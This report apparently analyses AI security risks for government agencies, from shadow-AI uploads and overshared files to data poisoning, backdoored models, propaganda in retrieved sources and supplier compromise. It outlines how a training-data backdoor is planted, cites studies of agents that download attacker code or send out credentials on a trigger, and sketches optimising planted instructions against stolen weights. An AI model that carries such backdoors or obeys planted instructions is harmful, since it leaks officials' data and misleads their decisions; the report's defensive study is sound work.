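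IBM's 2025 study of data breaches comes closer to measuring the cost of shadow AI itself. According to the consultancy BRG, IBM found that shadow AI contributed to 20 percent of the breaches it studied and added an average of $670,000 to their cost. This figure is per breach, so it isn't comparable with Ponemon's yearly total. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reported a 93 percent rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data to AI tools. That rise could come from staff using the tools nearly twice as much, without anyone becoming more careless. None of these figures gives a government agency a rate it could use in its own risk assessment.

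### Two government cases

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a state agency in New South Wales, Australia, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, a tool the agency had not authorised. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows of information about applicants to a housing programme, including names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive personal details. Times News Group's *NSW authority's AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* reports that 2,031 people were affected.

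The agency found no evidence that anyone had made the information public, but could not rule it out. A March 2026 entry in its public register of breaches still lists the period of exposure as "Ongoing". An agency can disconnect an intruder it finds on its own server, but after an upload it can only ask the company to delete the file and watch for copies elsewhere.

The better-known American case is less certain. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The files were unclassified but marked "for official use only", according to Techzine's *Director of cybersecurity service uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*. Four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department,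 gave the account of the uploads and the review that followed, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*.

CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT for work under a temporary exception to its block on the service. Its spokeswoman told MeriTalk reporter Hansen that the use was "short-term and limited" and that the department's controls were in place. In these statements, CISA did not confirm which documents he had uploaded. It says he last used the service in mid-July 2025, but Politico's sources described security warnings in the first week of August. On 5 February, Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala to list the documents and say whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them.

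Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, so his use was not shadow AI in the strict sense. But text entered under an exception still goes to the same company's servers. A threat model should therefore cover every tool outside the agency's control, including those that senior officials have permission to use. If Politico's account is right, automated monitoring detected the uploads. That would have helped the department investigate, but an alert sent after an upload can't undo the disclosure.

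### The notice of March 2026

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the US National Archives, oversees how federal agencies handle classified information and CUI. On 30 March, ISOO (2026) issued a notice that prohibits agency staff from entering either into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled", connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or otherwise connected to environments without the necessary accreditation or protection.

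Taken literally, this would forbid CUI on GenAI.mil, whose assistants run in suppliers' clouds and can search the web. ISOO probably did not intend that, because the notice also describes systems that take in public web data as common in regulated deployments. The ban more plausibly applies to connections with environments that do not meet the standard for the information. ISOO tells agencies to update their own policies, and each agency should say in its update which reading it follows.

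The notice describes three types of AI system:

| Type | What comes in | What happens to users' information |
|---|---|---|
| Open | New data from users, sensors or other systems | It may influence how the system behaves later |
| Closed | Only data from the time of creation or deployment | The system does not learn from it |
| One-way open | Outside information, such as web pages and licensed data | It stays within the session or a boundary set by the administrator |

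ISOO offers these types as a starting point for discussions between an agency's technical staff and the officials responsible for protecting information, and doesn't attach separate permissions to them. The types describe language models imperfectly, because ISOO counts a pre-trained model with no updates as closed but also says closed systems give the same output for the same input, which most assistants don't do. A product can also change type when someone switches on web search, so an agency has to classify the configuration it uses.

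The one-way open type sounds well suited to government work, since prompts stay in while fresh information comes in. Suppose a logistics officer asks such an assistant whether a shortage of a certain helicopter part could delay her unit's move in March. The arrangement can fail at three points:

1. The model writes a search query, which may name the part, the unit and the month. If the search service lies outside the boundary, sensitive information has already left, although nobody attacked anything.
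2. The search returns a hostile page, which may slant the answer.
3. The page contains a planted instruction that makes the assistant send data out, as EchoLeak did through the address of an image.

A system is one-way, letting information in but not out, only if its administrators control every outgoing request, including searches and image loads. They could let the assistant search a stored copy of selected web pages, which would keep the queries inside but make the answers less current. Even perfect control of outgoing requests protects only confidentiality, because a hostile page can still give an officer a false answer that she may act on.

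### Files that too many people may open

Official files can also reach the wrong reader without leaving the agency. Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves documents, emails and chats that the user already has permission to see. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* gives the example of a finance analyst who has always had permission to open a spreadsheet of bonuses but never looked for it. Copilot can now show it to the analyst when answering an ordinary question.

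Before AI assistants, a mistake of this kind often did little harm because a person had to suspect that the file existed and know where to look. Retrieval removes that obstacle, and the user may not realise that the answer came from a file meant for someone else.

Petri regards this as a data management failure that Copilot has merely exposed. That is a fair description of the cause, and it makes whoever owns the files responsible for fixing it. But Copilot makes harm more likely even if the permissions stay the same, so an agency that accepted loose permissions when staff had to browse through folders can't assume they are still acceptable after it installs an assistant. Loose permissions also let an intruder with a stolen account find more, as Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* points out.

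Petri advises administrators to first exclude obviously sensitive areas from Copilot's searches, then look for less obvious problems. Microsoft sells tools that report who can open what and find sites with no owner or no recent activity. Administrators can then archive these sites or make them read-only, which prevents changes but doesn't by itself stop people or assistants from reading the contents. A simple check is to log in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant about salaries, disciplinary cases and unannounced contracts.

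The Pentagon's push to open every component's data to the others makes this work more urgent. A permission error that would expose a file to one office's staff could expose it to much of the department if the file were in a shared repository.

### A sensitive answer from harmless records

Correct permissions don't prevent aggregation, in which separate pieces of information reveal more together than any does alone. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave MeriTalk the hypothetical example of an assistant working out which military units will be unready.

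With invented numbers, the inference could work like this:

- *Maintenance:* A unit has 12 helicopters. Four go in for inspection on 1 March, and each needs a new seal before it can fly again.
- *Supply:* The depot has one seal. The next delivery arrives on 20 April.
- *Deployment:* The unit must provide ten helicopters from 25 March.

Only one of the four helicopters gets the seal, so for at least 26 days the unit has nine of the ten helicopters it needs. An adversary who knew this could choose the best time to act. But the maintenance schedule doesn't include the deployment, and the supply record doesn't show which unit is waiting for seals.

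A human analyst with all three records could do the same subtraction, but would need a reason to collect them. A supply clerk might ask an assistant, "Which units should get spare parts first?" and get an answer that reveals the unit's weakness. The clerk might then forward that answer in an ordinary email without anyone having knowingly broken a rule.

In the US, Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the normal standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. The helicopter shortage could well qualify.

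Someone has to recognise the compilation before it spreads. This is feasible for a report that takes an office a week to write, but an assistant creates a new compilation with each question, and no classification official sees it. Reviewing every combination in advance is also impossible, because just 20 datasets can form more than a million combinations of two or more.

ISOO's notice doesn't mention compilations. It bans staff from entering classified information, but in the helicopter example nobody does. The sensitive information first appears in the output. If it qualifies as Secret, a platform approved only for unclassified data now holds it in the conversation, the log and perhaps the project's memory.

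Software that tracks labels doesn't catch this either, because three unclassified records produce an answer with an unclassified label.

Officials would do better to list the conclusions that need protection, such as how many aircraft a named unit can fly on a future date. Testers could then try to obtain them from an ordinary account, and a filter could block such answers. The filter would have to block them for every unit, because blocking them only for weak units would identify those units. A determined user could still ask for the three records separately and do the arithmetic. To prevent that, the agency would have to stop most accounts from searching all three datasets, which conflicts with the department's aim of sharing them. Under existing rules, officials can classify a dangerous conclusion once someone has noticed it, but the rules give them no practical way to notice it in time.

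### Prompts and logs as a target

Stored conversations can be more useful to a spy than the files behind them. Suppose an official spends a month asking about a foreign port's depth, its fuel storage and the nearest hospitals. The answers may all be public, but the questions together suggest a planned operation. The conversations also contain finished conclusions, such as the helicopter shortage, so a thief doesn't need to obtain the underlying records or analyse them.

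Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, reported in October that an AI service had exposed 17.6 million files, including private AI chats and business documents. Outsiders could reach the files, but this doesn't prove that anyone copied them. The case didn't involve a government platform, but it shows how much data an AI service can hold.

Logs also weaken access rights inside an agency. When the platform copies a passage from a restricted file into the log, anyone who can read the log can read the passage, even without permission to open the file. The supplier's staff may also be able to read the log, depending on the contract and the technical controls.

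Deleting the logs quickly would reduce this risk, but investigators need them to find out which document led an agent to act. One compromise is to log the full text of web pages and mail from strangers, which are a likely source of planted instructions and may disappear later. For internal files, the log would record only the file's name, its version and the location of the passage. An investigator would need permission to open the file, and the agency would have to keep old versions for as long as it keeps the log. Prompts and answers could still contain sensitive text, so the agency would need to limit how long it keeps them and record who reads them.

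### Whether approved platforms leak less

Staff with a good official assistant plausibly have less reason to use a public one, which is the argument for a platform such as GenAI.mil. The NSW spreadsheet would have stayed under the government's control if the employee had used an approved tool. GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users don't prove that it reduces the use of public chatbots, because someone who has registered may still use one at home or on a phone. There doesn't appear to be a public comparison of shadow AI use before and after the platform opened. NOTUS reported that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess the cyber security risks of both authorised and unauthorised AI software. That assessment could provide the comparison.

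The argument against a central official platform is that it collects a whole department's prompts and connects them to the department's files, whereas public chatbots receive scattered pieces of government work. The platform makes staff less likely to paste work into outside tools, but it increases the damage that loose permissions, aggregation and stolen logs can do.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of loss. Text that an employee pastes into a public service leaves the agency's control every time, usually in small amounts and often without known harm. Text on an approved platform leaves only if a safeguard fails, but then the loss could be very large. For most agencies the approved platform is still the better choice, because they can limit the size of that loss. Unlike with a public chatbot, they can store each command's conversations separately, delete them on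 a schedule and connect a new dataset only after checking who will be able to search it.

An agency can also count its staff's connections to outside AI services before and after the launch to find out whether the platform is reducing leakage. If the number hardly falls, the agency has added a large new target without removing much of the old risk. It should then ask staff what the public tools do better.

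## Poisoned models and manipulated sources

An approved platform can keep all its users' secrets and still give them false answers. Some attackers want only a plausible wrong answer, because an official may act on it. Planted instructions can produce one, as with the job applicant's hidden sentence, but so can false or slanted information, which contains no command for a filter to detect.

An attacker can introduce such information at three points:

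| Point of entry | Access needed | How long the effect lasts | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A place to publish text that the developer's crawler may collect | Until the supplier replaces the model, though later training may weaken it | The developer, by inspecting the data; users only if they happen to set it off |
| The model or its fine-tuning | The right to change the model file or supply training examples | Until someone restores a clean version | The supplier, or anyone else who holds the model file |
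| Sources retrieved for an answer | A web page, or write access to a document collection | As long as the search index or collection holds the text | A user who checks the sources, or the collection's owner |

Retrieved sources give the attacker the most control. A false web page can affect answers as soon as it is in the search index, and the attacker can rewrite it if it doesn't work. Someone who poisons training data may wait months and can't be sure which models, if any, will learn from the text.

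### How a backdoor gets into a model

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A backdoor aimed at a defence ministry might work like this:

1. The attacker picks a trigger, such as the name of a recurring exercise, and a behaviour, such as underestimating the fuel it needs.
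2. The attacker publishes many documents in which the two occur together.
3. The developer's crawler collects some of these documents, and filters discard part of what it collects.
4. During training, the model predicts each next token in the remaining documents, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to improve those predictions. After enough examples, the exercise's name makes a low estimate more likely.
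5. The developer trains the model further on selected conversations to make it helpful and safe. The exercise doesn't come up in them, so this training may leave the association in place.
6. The model passes its tests for the same reason.
7. A planner asks about the exercise and gets a low figure.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated this whole sequence with a subtly wrong estimate. Researchers have tested parts of it with other behaviours.

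### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples for large models as for small ones. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team came mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI.

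The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these received over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, received about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

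The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 is enough for a reader to notice the damage, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team taught an existing model to switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

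Anthropic itself described the behaviours as "low-stakes". It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, but users also notice it easily. An attacker who wants plausible wrong answers has to teach a more precise behaviour that users won't report. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined backdoored models of up to 24 billion parameters, but the backdoors only made them switch language, which is just as harmless. The figure of 250 therefore shows that a very small share of the data can be enough, but a threat model shouldn't assume that it applies to every backdoor.

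### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a harmful behaviour through the full training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. Poisoned documents in the pretraining data taught the models to download and run a program from the attacker's web address whenever the trigger appeared. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

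One trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target's computers. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. Poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of the training text.

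| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Unusual punctuation | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

These results come from documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. Documents that imitated a conversation with an assistant were much less effective, reaching only 3.2 percent with the file path on the largest model. Plain prose is also harder for developers to filter out.

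Counting 32 tries as one overstates how reliable the backdoor is on a single use. An 8 percent chance of success per try would be enough to produce the 92.7 percent figure. But that rate is still sufficient for an attacker who needs only one success among thousands of daily uses.

Training a model to produce the harmful command also required far more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the training text contained roughly half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the punctuation trigger on 1.4 percent of prompts, down from 20.0 percent in the comparable run. They trained only one model at each lower rate and didn't test the file-path trigger at those rates. They also used the same amount of text for every model, so the experiment can't show whether harmful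 backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the text.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one, and the poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger.

The file-path result matters most for governments. A foreign intelligence service could choose a trigger found almost only in one ministry's files, such as its way of naming folders. Millions of people could then use the public version of the model for years without setting off the backdoor, so a product's popularity is little evidence that it is free of backdoors.

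### From a web comment to training data

An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for one route, comments posted under web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4 percent of the pages in a large sample from Common Crawl had comments.
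- 71.9 percent of simulated comments survived when software extracted the page's text.
- 5.5 percent of the pages with extracted comments passed the filters that an openly documented developer uses.

The product is 0.13 percent, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 poisoned documents. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if every site accepted the post. At the same rate, placing half a million documents would take over 12 million comments, which is a large campaign even for a state.

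These estimates could be too low or too high for a real attacker. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites, so they couldn't measure how often real sites block automated comments. Commercial developers may also filter differently. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so nobody knows whether 250 short comments would have the same effect.

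Graf and colleagues also tested whether poisoning could create a general preference with no trigger, which is closer to propaganda. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19.0 percentage points. Training on clean conversations reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment larger models kept more of the backdoor.

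The two experiments differ in many ways, so no single cause explains the gap. One plausible reason is that clean conversations often involve comparing options, which may correct a general bias, but never involve a secret trigger. If so, poisoned training data is better suited to attacking one ministry than to changing a model's answers for everyone. Banning foreign models would not prevent poisoning, because domestic developers collect text from the same web.

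### Backdoors added in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, selected set of examples. An attacker needs more access at this stage, but developers often buy the examples from contractors, where a hostile intelligence service could place someone.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An agency that adapts a model with its own data therefore can't rely on a large number of clean examples to offset a few poisoned ones.

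Reading the fine-tuning examples doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes poisoned examples in which requests that contain a trigger are answered only with the word "Sure". A reviewer would find no harmful text in those answers, yet the fine-tuned model follows "Sure" with harmful content.

Triggers can also depend on the date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned to send out login credentials only when the date in its system instructions falls in 2026. A tester who examined that agent in December 2025 would have seen nothing wrong, and an official could have authorised it on that honest evidence a few weeks before the backdoor became active.

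According to ExecutiveGov, Google has said that it doesn't train its public models on what defence staff enter. If so, a disloyal employee can't poison those models by typing false statements into GenAI.mil, although the statements could still end up in a project's memory.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that can detect backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. The scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. According to The Hacker News (2026), it gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how much they disturb the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one.

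*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 13. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

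The scanner is weaker against triggers without a fixed wording. A backdoor might respond to formal language, or to any question about a certain region, leaving no single phrase to recover. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that such triggers remain difficult to detect. The scanner also has trouble with backdoors that have no fixed output, such as one that makes the model underestimate fuel requirements, because the figure changes with each question.

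Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites detectors that recognised almost perfectly when a test model was about to misbehave, even though they had no information about the trigger. But researchers had built those models themselves and knew what misbehaviour to look for.

All of these methods need the model file. A ministry that rents Gemini or ChatGPT as a service can't run them and has to ask the supplier for the results.

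### What a buyer can test from outside

A buyer without the model file or the training data can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which can never rule out a backdoor because the buyer may not guess the trigger. An input close to the trigger may not activate the backdoor either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors it studied, but similar-looking triggers mostly failed to set off Souly and colleagues' backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) got no closer than phrases like "you are now deployed" to one model's real trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and none of those phrases set off the backdoor.

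But a buyer knows its own environment better than anyone else does, and a trigger aimed at that buyer has to occur there. A useful test would therefore go as follows:

1. Build a copy of the real workplace, with its folder names, unit titles, forms and system instructions, but with no sensitive contents.
2. Give the assistant ordinary tasks in it and record every command and outgoing request as well as the text of its answers.
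3. Change one detail at a time. Testers should set the date forward past the end of the authorisation, and vary the user's location, network address and language. The test backdoors in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) depended on exactly such details, including a user in Reykjavik.
4. Repeat each version many times. If 300 runs show nothing, the backdoor probably fires on fewer than 1 percent of runs under those conditions. The result says nothing about conditions that nobody tried.
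5. Repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

The fourth step is expensive. Twenty details with 300 runs each come to 6,000 runs, before anyone combines two of them.

An outgoing command is also much easier to spot than a bad estimate. To find bad estimates, testers need questions with known answers on subjects an enemy would care about. They need to ask each question twice, once with the real names and once with invented ones. If a fuel estimate drops when the real exercise's name appears, testers should investigate. Comparing two suppliers' models can help, but agreement between them proves little if both were trained on the same poisoned pages.

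### Propaganda that chatbots repeat

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots in bulk is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counted 150 sites, which republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers instead of producing original content. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Nukta.

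Few people seem to read the network's sites. According to The Decoder, one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, therefore suspected that the network was writing for machines, and called this "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes this only as a "potential intent". The low readership could also mean that the propaganda was unsuccessful.

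In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about 33 percent of the time. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a much lower rate. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the study put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Five percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to websites linked to the Kremlin.

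The audits asked about different things, which probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard started from stories that the network was known to have spread. If hardly anyone else has written about an invented event, a search for it returns mostly the network's own pages. The other study asked about Kremlin-linked narratives more broadly, and for many of those, reliable reporting competes for the top results. NewsGuard also tested more products, and suppliers may have blocked some of the sites in the meantime. In the UTS article's test of two NewsGuard prompts, ChatGPT and Copilot called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers, though the article describes the test as anecdotal.

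The lower figure is a better guide to everyday questions about Russia, and the higher one to questions an adversary has prepared for. Defence staff ask many of the second kind, about subjects with few independent sources, such as a small port, a little-known militia or the first hours of a crisis. An agency that wants to know its exposure should test its assistant on such subjects, because an average over popular topics would mislead it.

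Neither audit shows that propaganda has changed the models themselves. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false page it never saw in training, and its user cannot tell this from a falsehood learned in training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) blames training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data". An agency can identify the source by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If the falsehoods disappear, the agency can exclude the sites from search, but if they remain, only the supplier can remove them.

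### Stored search results on GenAI.mil

The CDAO's launch announcement claimed that Gemini's link to Google Search makes outputs "reliable" and greatly reduces hallucinations, the plausible statements that models make up. Search can reduce hallucinations because it gives the model a text to follow. It doesn't help when that text is false, because the model can then faithfully repeat the false claims, as the page's author intended.

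ChatGPT Mil appears to read stored copies of web pages, and some service members worried that these could damage the integrity of their data, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement to some federal customers, though it doesn't name ChatGPT Mil among them. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that stored pages can still contain false information or malicious instructions, and that results may not show when the system saved the pages.

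Storing pages prevents an attacker from swapping a page's contents between an officer's question and the answer, or from showing a special version to visitors from a military network. But a false report may remain in the store after its publisher has corrected it. An investigator who opens the live page a week later may find nothing wrong with it, which is another reason to keep the retrieved passage in the log.

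The risk from manipulated sources depends on the task. An officer who asks about leave policy needs only the department's own documents, which an attacker could change only with write access. The Decoder's *Pentagon debuts GenAI.mil platform with Google while eyeing rival models* also lists intelligence analysis among GenAI.mil's intended uses, and an analyst needs outside sources. One defence official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for "search functionality or scraping certain sources".

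For such work, the platform could show the origin and age of each source next to the claim it supports. It should also group pages that copy the same text. Forty sites carrying one Russian agency report are a single source, but an assistant that counts each page separately could describe the report as widely confirmed.

### Whether staff notice

The last safeguard is the official who reads the answer. No public experiment appears to have measured how often GenAI.mil's users catch a wrong answer. The available evidence is anecdotal. BGR reported that some officials found it hard to balance the assistant's output against their own judgement. In a letter to the force quoted by Lopez, Hegseth wrote that AI "should be your teammate", which may encourage trust but isn't evidence that people trust the answers too much.

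Checking citations catches only some errors. An official who checks a source the model invented finds a dead link or an unrelated page. But a page written by an attacker exists and supports the answer word for word, so checking it may make the official more confident in a false answer. A backdoored model can also give a false estimate without a citation, and the official would then have to redo the calculation to find the error.

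An agency could test how often its own staff catch manipulated answers. It might give two groups the same 20 questions and give one group the assistant's answers as well, four of them wrong in ways an attacker would choose. The agency would then count how many of the wrong answers the assisted group accepts and how often the other group makes the same mistakes. It would also have to count the correct answers that people reject, because someone who distrusts every answer catches every error but gains nothing from the assistant. Until an agency has such figures, it has no basis for assuming in a risk assessment that staff will catch most manipulated answers.

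### A briefing in which every sentence is true

A manipulated answer can contain only true statements. Suppose a procurement officer asks an assistant with web search how reliably a company delivers. The company has completed 20 public contracts, 14 on time and six late. Under several names, it publishes 30 well-written pages about the 14 successes and none about the six late ones. The assistant retrieves the eight best-matching pages, which describe eight on-time deliveries, and writes that it found eight documented deliveries, all on time.

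That sentence and the pages it cites are all true, but the officer now believes that the company is always punctual, when it was late on 30 percent of its contracts. The officer would find no error by opening the links, and software that compares the answer with its sources would approve it. A search of the training data or a scan of the model would also find nothing, because the model worked properly.

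A threat model that covers only false statements would therefore miss the attack. A better test is whether someone with an interest in the decision secretly influenced which facts reached the official. The 30 pages meet this test because the company hid that it had written them, while an openly published brochure does not, since an official knows how to discount it. The test can be hard to apply because companies and governments have always promoted favourable facts, and an honest analyst also has to leave things out.

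The officer is more likely to notice the selection if she asks how many contracts the company has completed and how many were late. Answering that requires a complete list, which the contracting authorities hold and the company can't dilute with more web pages. It also helps to ask what evidence would count against the conclusion, provided the assistant runs a new search instead of rereading the same eight pages.

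Analysts often can't work out what is missing from a briefing because they have no complete list to check it against. Nobody keeps a register of everything that has happened in a foreign port, for example. An agency could have a second analyst answer important questions from separately chosen sources, without seeing the first briefing. That takes up much of the time the assistant was meant to save, so it is realistic only for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

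## The supplier as part of the threat model

An agency can check an assistant's answers against other sources, but it can do little if the supplier loses control of the product, changes it or switches it off. Every buyer trusts the supplier's staff, cloud, subcontractors and process for replacing models. The buyer also trusts that the supplier will remain willing and legally free to serve it.

This trust can fail in three ways. In a compromise, an attacker gains control of something at the supplier. In an unannounced change, the supplier alters the product in good faith, and the agency doesn't know its test results are out of date. In a withdrawal, the assistant stops working or refuses certain work because a company or government has decided it should. No single safeguard covers all three, and some conflict. Freezing a model's version prevents unannounced changes but leaves its known weaknesses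 in place. A second supplier helps after a withdrawal but gives attackers another company to target.

### What the supplier can reach

The supplier's access and control depend on how the agency buys the model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the main options for governments. An agency that pays per request sends its data to a model the supplier runs and secures. If the agency buys a dedicated copy, it can sometimes keep it inside a government-approved cloud, where the version doesn't change unexpectedly.

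Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, is an unusually well-documented dedicated copy because Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon put the details on record. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Monitoring software scores each prompt for risk, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new model before anyone uses it.

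Anthropic supplied this evidence and the government didn't rebut it. It doesn't cover Gemini for Government or ChatGPT Mil, whose buyers need to find out separately who can read, change or stop the product. With Claude Gov, the department still has to trust the cloud operator that hosts the running model and the Anthropic staff who decide what the next model learns.

### Break-ins and stolen weights

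The security incidents at AI suppliers already described, such as the tampered Amazon Q update, the theft of access keys from a vendor's testing environment and the 302.ai leak, mostly affected the software and accounts around the model. Attackers can also get a supplier's data through its contractors. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, which analysed website use for OpenAI, had copied the names and email addresses of some users of OpenAI's developer platform. The intruder didn't get their chats or keys, but a list of a supplier's customers helps attackers phish them.

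A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would gain something more lasting. Congress takes the possibility seriously enough that section 6601 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. For a government that uses the stolen model, the danger is that the thief can prepare attacks on it unseen:

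1. The thief runs the model on private machines, where the supplier can't watch or ban anyone.
2. The thief picks a goal, such as a tool call that mails a file to an outside address, and drafts a text to plant in a document.
3. A program uses the weights to calculate how replacing each token in that text would change the probability of the tool call. A customer of the public service sees only the model's output and has to guess.
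4. The program makes the most promising replacements and repeats the calculation, thousands of times if necessary.
5. The thief tries the result on a mock-up of the ministry's assistant and sends the ministry only the finished text.

A thief who has stolen the model can practise attacks in private on a close copy of the assistant. Other attackers have to choose between a close copy that the supplier monitors and a private but poorer one. The thief still lacks the agency's documents, system instructions and tools, and may also lack the filters around the model, which can be separate programs. Limits on what the assistant is allowed to do hold however well the attacker has practised. But if the supplier fine-tuned the model on an agency's data, the thief may be able to make it repeat some of that data.

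Nobody can cancel stolen model weights the way an agency can cancel a stolen password. The supplier can only replace the model, and the new one may share some of the old one's weaknesses. A contract should therefore oblige the supplier to report a suspected theft quickly, so that the agency can reduce the assistant's permissions in the meantime. Dedicated copies put the weights in more places, and if one of those is a government cloud, the government is also responsible for guarding them.

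### An update can undo a test

When a supplier patches a mail server, a reviewer can compare the old code with the new, but this doesn't work for a language model. Anthropic can't update a Claude model as it would ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. The weights differ throughout, and a reviewer couldn't tell from a list of the differences which behaviour has changed. Tests of the old model are therefore weak evidence about the new one, even if both have the same product name.

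Switching models can greatly change an agency's exposure, even when the supplier, tools and permissions stay the same. An agency that moved from Opus 5 to Mythos 5 based on Opus 5's result in Anthropic's browser test, measured without added safeguards, would underestimate its exposure more than sixfold.

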